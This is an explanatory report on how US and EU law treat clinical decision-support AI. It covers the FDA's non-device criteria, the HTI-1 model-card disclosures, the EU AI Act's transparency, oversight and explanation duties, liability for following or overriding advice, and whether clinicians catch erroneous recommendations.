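A hospital can help a doctor decide whether to trust a system's diagnosis over her own by recording past disagreements. Suppose doctors and a skin-lesion system disagreed in 200 cases, and laboratory tests later showed that the system was right in 110, the doctors in 60 and neither in 30. A doctor who disagrees with the system would know that it is right more often than doctors are in such cases, but still wrong in 45% of them. If most of the doctors' 60 successes involved scarred skin, she would have a good reason to trust her own judgement there. She could use this record without seeing the system's reasoning. A similar record for treatments would be much harder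 to compile, because the hospital never learns how a patient would have fared on the treatment the doctor did not choose.

### When American law exempts decision support from device regulation

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), explains that the FDA calls the exempt software "non-device" decision support and regulates the rest as devices. To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria:

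1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion means that software that reads X-rays or mammograms is always a device, however readable its model. The fourth comes closest to a legal right to reasons. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document whose current edition dates from 29 January, sets out what developers should disclose to meet it:

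- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they explain the basis for the software's recommendations, even when the software is complex or proprietary, without overloading clinicians with information. The information it recommends disclosing does not include the model's weights or code, and it mentions machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. An opaque model might therefore qualify if its developer disclosed enough about its inputs, data and testing. But the FDA also says that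 it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. This is hard for a deep network, though easy for software that matches a patient to a guideline. The FDA does not say whether good test results could make up for not showing it.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving it to the fourth makes little practical difference and that the FDA still has not explained which decisions are "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the term could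 cover many areas of health care.

The emergency physician's system would probably count as a medical device. The FDA's examples of such devices include software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration, and an alarm for sepsis. Making the system readable would not exempt it, because an additive model that raised the same urgent alarm would give her no more time to review it.

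Software that gives a specific diagnosis or tells the clinician what to do normally fails the FDA's third criterion, while software that offers a ranked list of treatments can pass. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. This exception covers, for example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from familiar facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not software that uses the same facts to predict an event in the next 24 hours.

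Software that fails any of the criteria can still be sold as a device, even if its reasoning is completely opaque, but its manufacturer must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, usually through the 510(k) route. Developers can therefore either enable clinicians to review the advice or accept regulation. Developers of software that analyzes images or raises urgent alarms don't have this choice and must accept regulation. Regulation is not a strong safeguard because it doesn't guarantee good evidence about patients' outcomes, and most AI devices have reached the market without outcome trials.

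### Disclosure in electronic health records

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers decision support built into electronic health records. The federal health IT office, ONC, certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review. HTI-1 requires developers that supply predictive tools as part of certified software to disclose facts about them called source attributes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule covers any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation.

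The attributes include who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and the data used to train and test it. Users must be able to see a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. These "model cards" describe the tool in general, so the emergency physician could not learn from them which of the man's readings led to the 30%.

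ONC's proposed rule HTI-5 would remove the model card requirement. ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compares model cards to nutrition labels. In late August 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page still described HTI-5 as a proposed rule, so the requirement had not yet been removed. If ONC adopts the proposal unchanged, the requirement will end on the date of the final rule.

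A hospital's analysts can use a model card before installation to check whether the patients in the training data resemble their own, though ONC may be right that few clinicians benefit from reading one during a consultation. Without the rule, the analysts would have to rely on what the vendor chose to publish or agreed to disclose in a contract.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups of people and any features that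 help explain the output. The article does not explicitly require a model to be readable, so a developer could read it as allowing an opaque system with thorough instructions.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and "disregard, override or reverse" it. Pozzi and colleagues quote that last requirement and object that rules of this kind leave clinicians to work out for themselves when overruling a system is justified.

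Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not describe the model's calculation. The right applies only to high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whom triage software placed at the back of the queue might therefore have a right to an explanation, while a woman whose mammogram an AI system misread would usually have none under this article.

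Hospitals cannot yet rely on most of these protections. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the listed uses, such as triage, and the later one to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, medical devices must still meet the EU's existing device law.

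### Liability for following or overriding advice

Courts have decided few cases about clinicians who followed or rejected AI advice, so much of what lawyers say about liability is a prediction from general principles. In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague and that this caused harm. A clinician is not negligent simply for following or overriding a system.

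In the invented case of the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia, the 10% estimate would help explain why the physician chose a general ward, but it probably would not excuse the decision if the woman had been visibly struggling to breathe. If the system had given a high score and the physician had overridden it, a court would want to know why. A note made at the time, such as "score based on oxygen reading before treatment", would help the physician more than an explanation she thought of later.

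*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that clinicians remain responsible for ensuring that a decision serves the patient's interests and does not merely match a statistical forecast. It also warns against asking patients to choose between a doctor and a system when they cannot assess either. The standard of care could still change. Today, a physician might look careless for relying on a warning system that nobody had tested locally. If most emergency departments came to use a well-tested system, ignoring it without a reason might look careless instead.

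A patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the patient has shown that it is likely. Otherwise, the manufacturer of an opaque system could avoid liability because nobody can work out what went wrong.

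### Being able to review advice and catching its errors

American and European law both rely on clinicians to notice bad advice. The FDA's fourth criterion concerns whether developers intend and enable clinicians to review a recommendation, not how often clinicians do so or how many errors they catch. Clinicians who are able to review recommendations can still miss many errors. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models.

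The FDA recognises part of this problem by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption. But a family doctor with ten minutes for each patient may skip the validation results even when the decision isn't urgent. The software could still qualify for the exemption with that information available, but her patients would be no safer if she didn't read it.

The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. A developer could use such a test to measure how often clinicians catch errors. Suppose 80 clinicians each review 20 recommendations, four of which are wrong, and only half of the clinicians can see the information that the FDA wants developers to disclose. Each half reviews 160 wrong recommendations in total. If the clinicians with the information correct 110 of them and the others correct 50, the information is helping. If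 the figures are 53 and 50, it makes little difference. The guidance does not require such a test or set a minimum share of errors that clinicians should catch.
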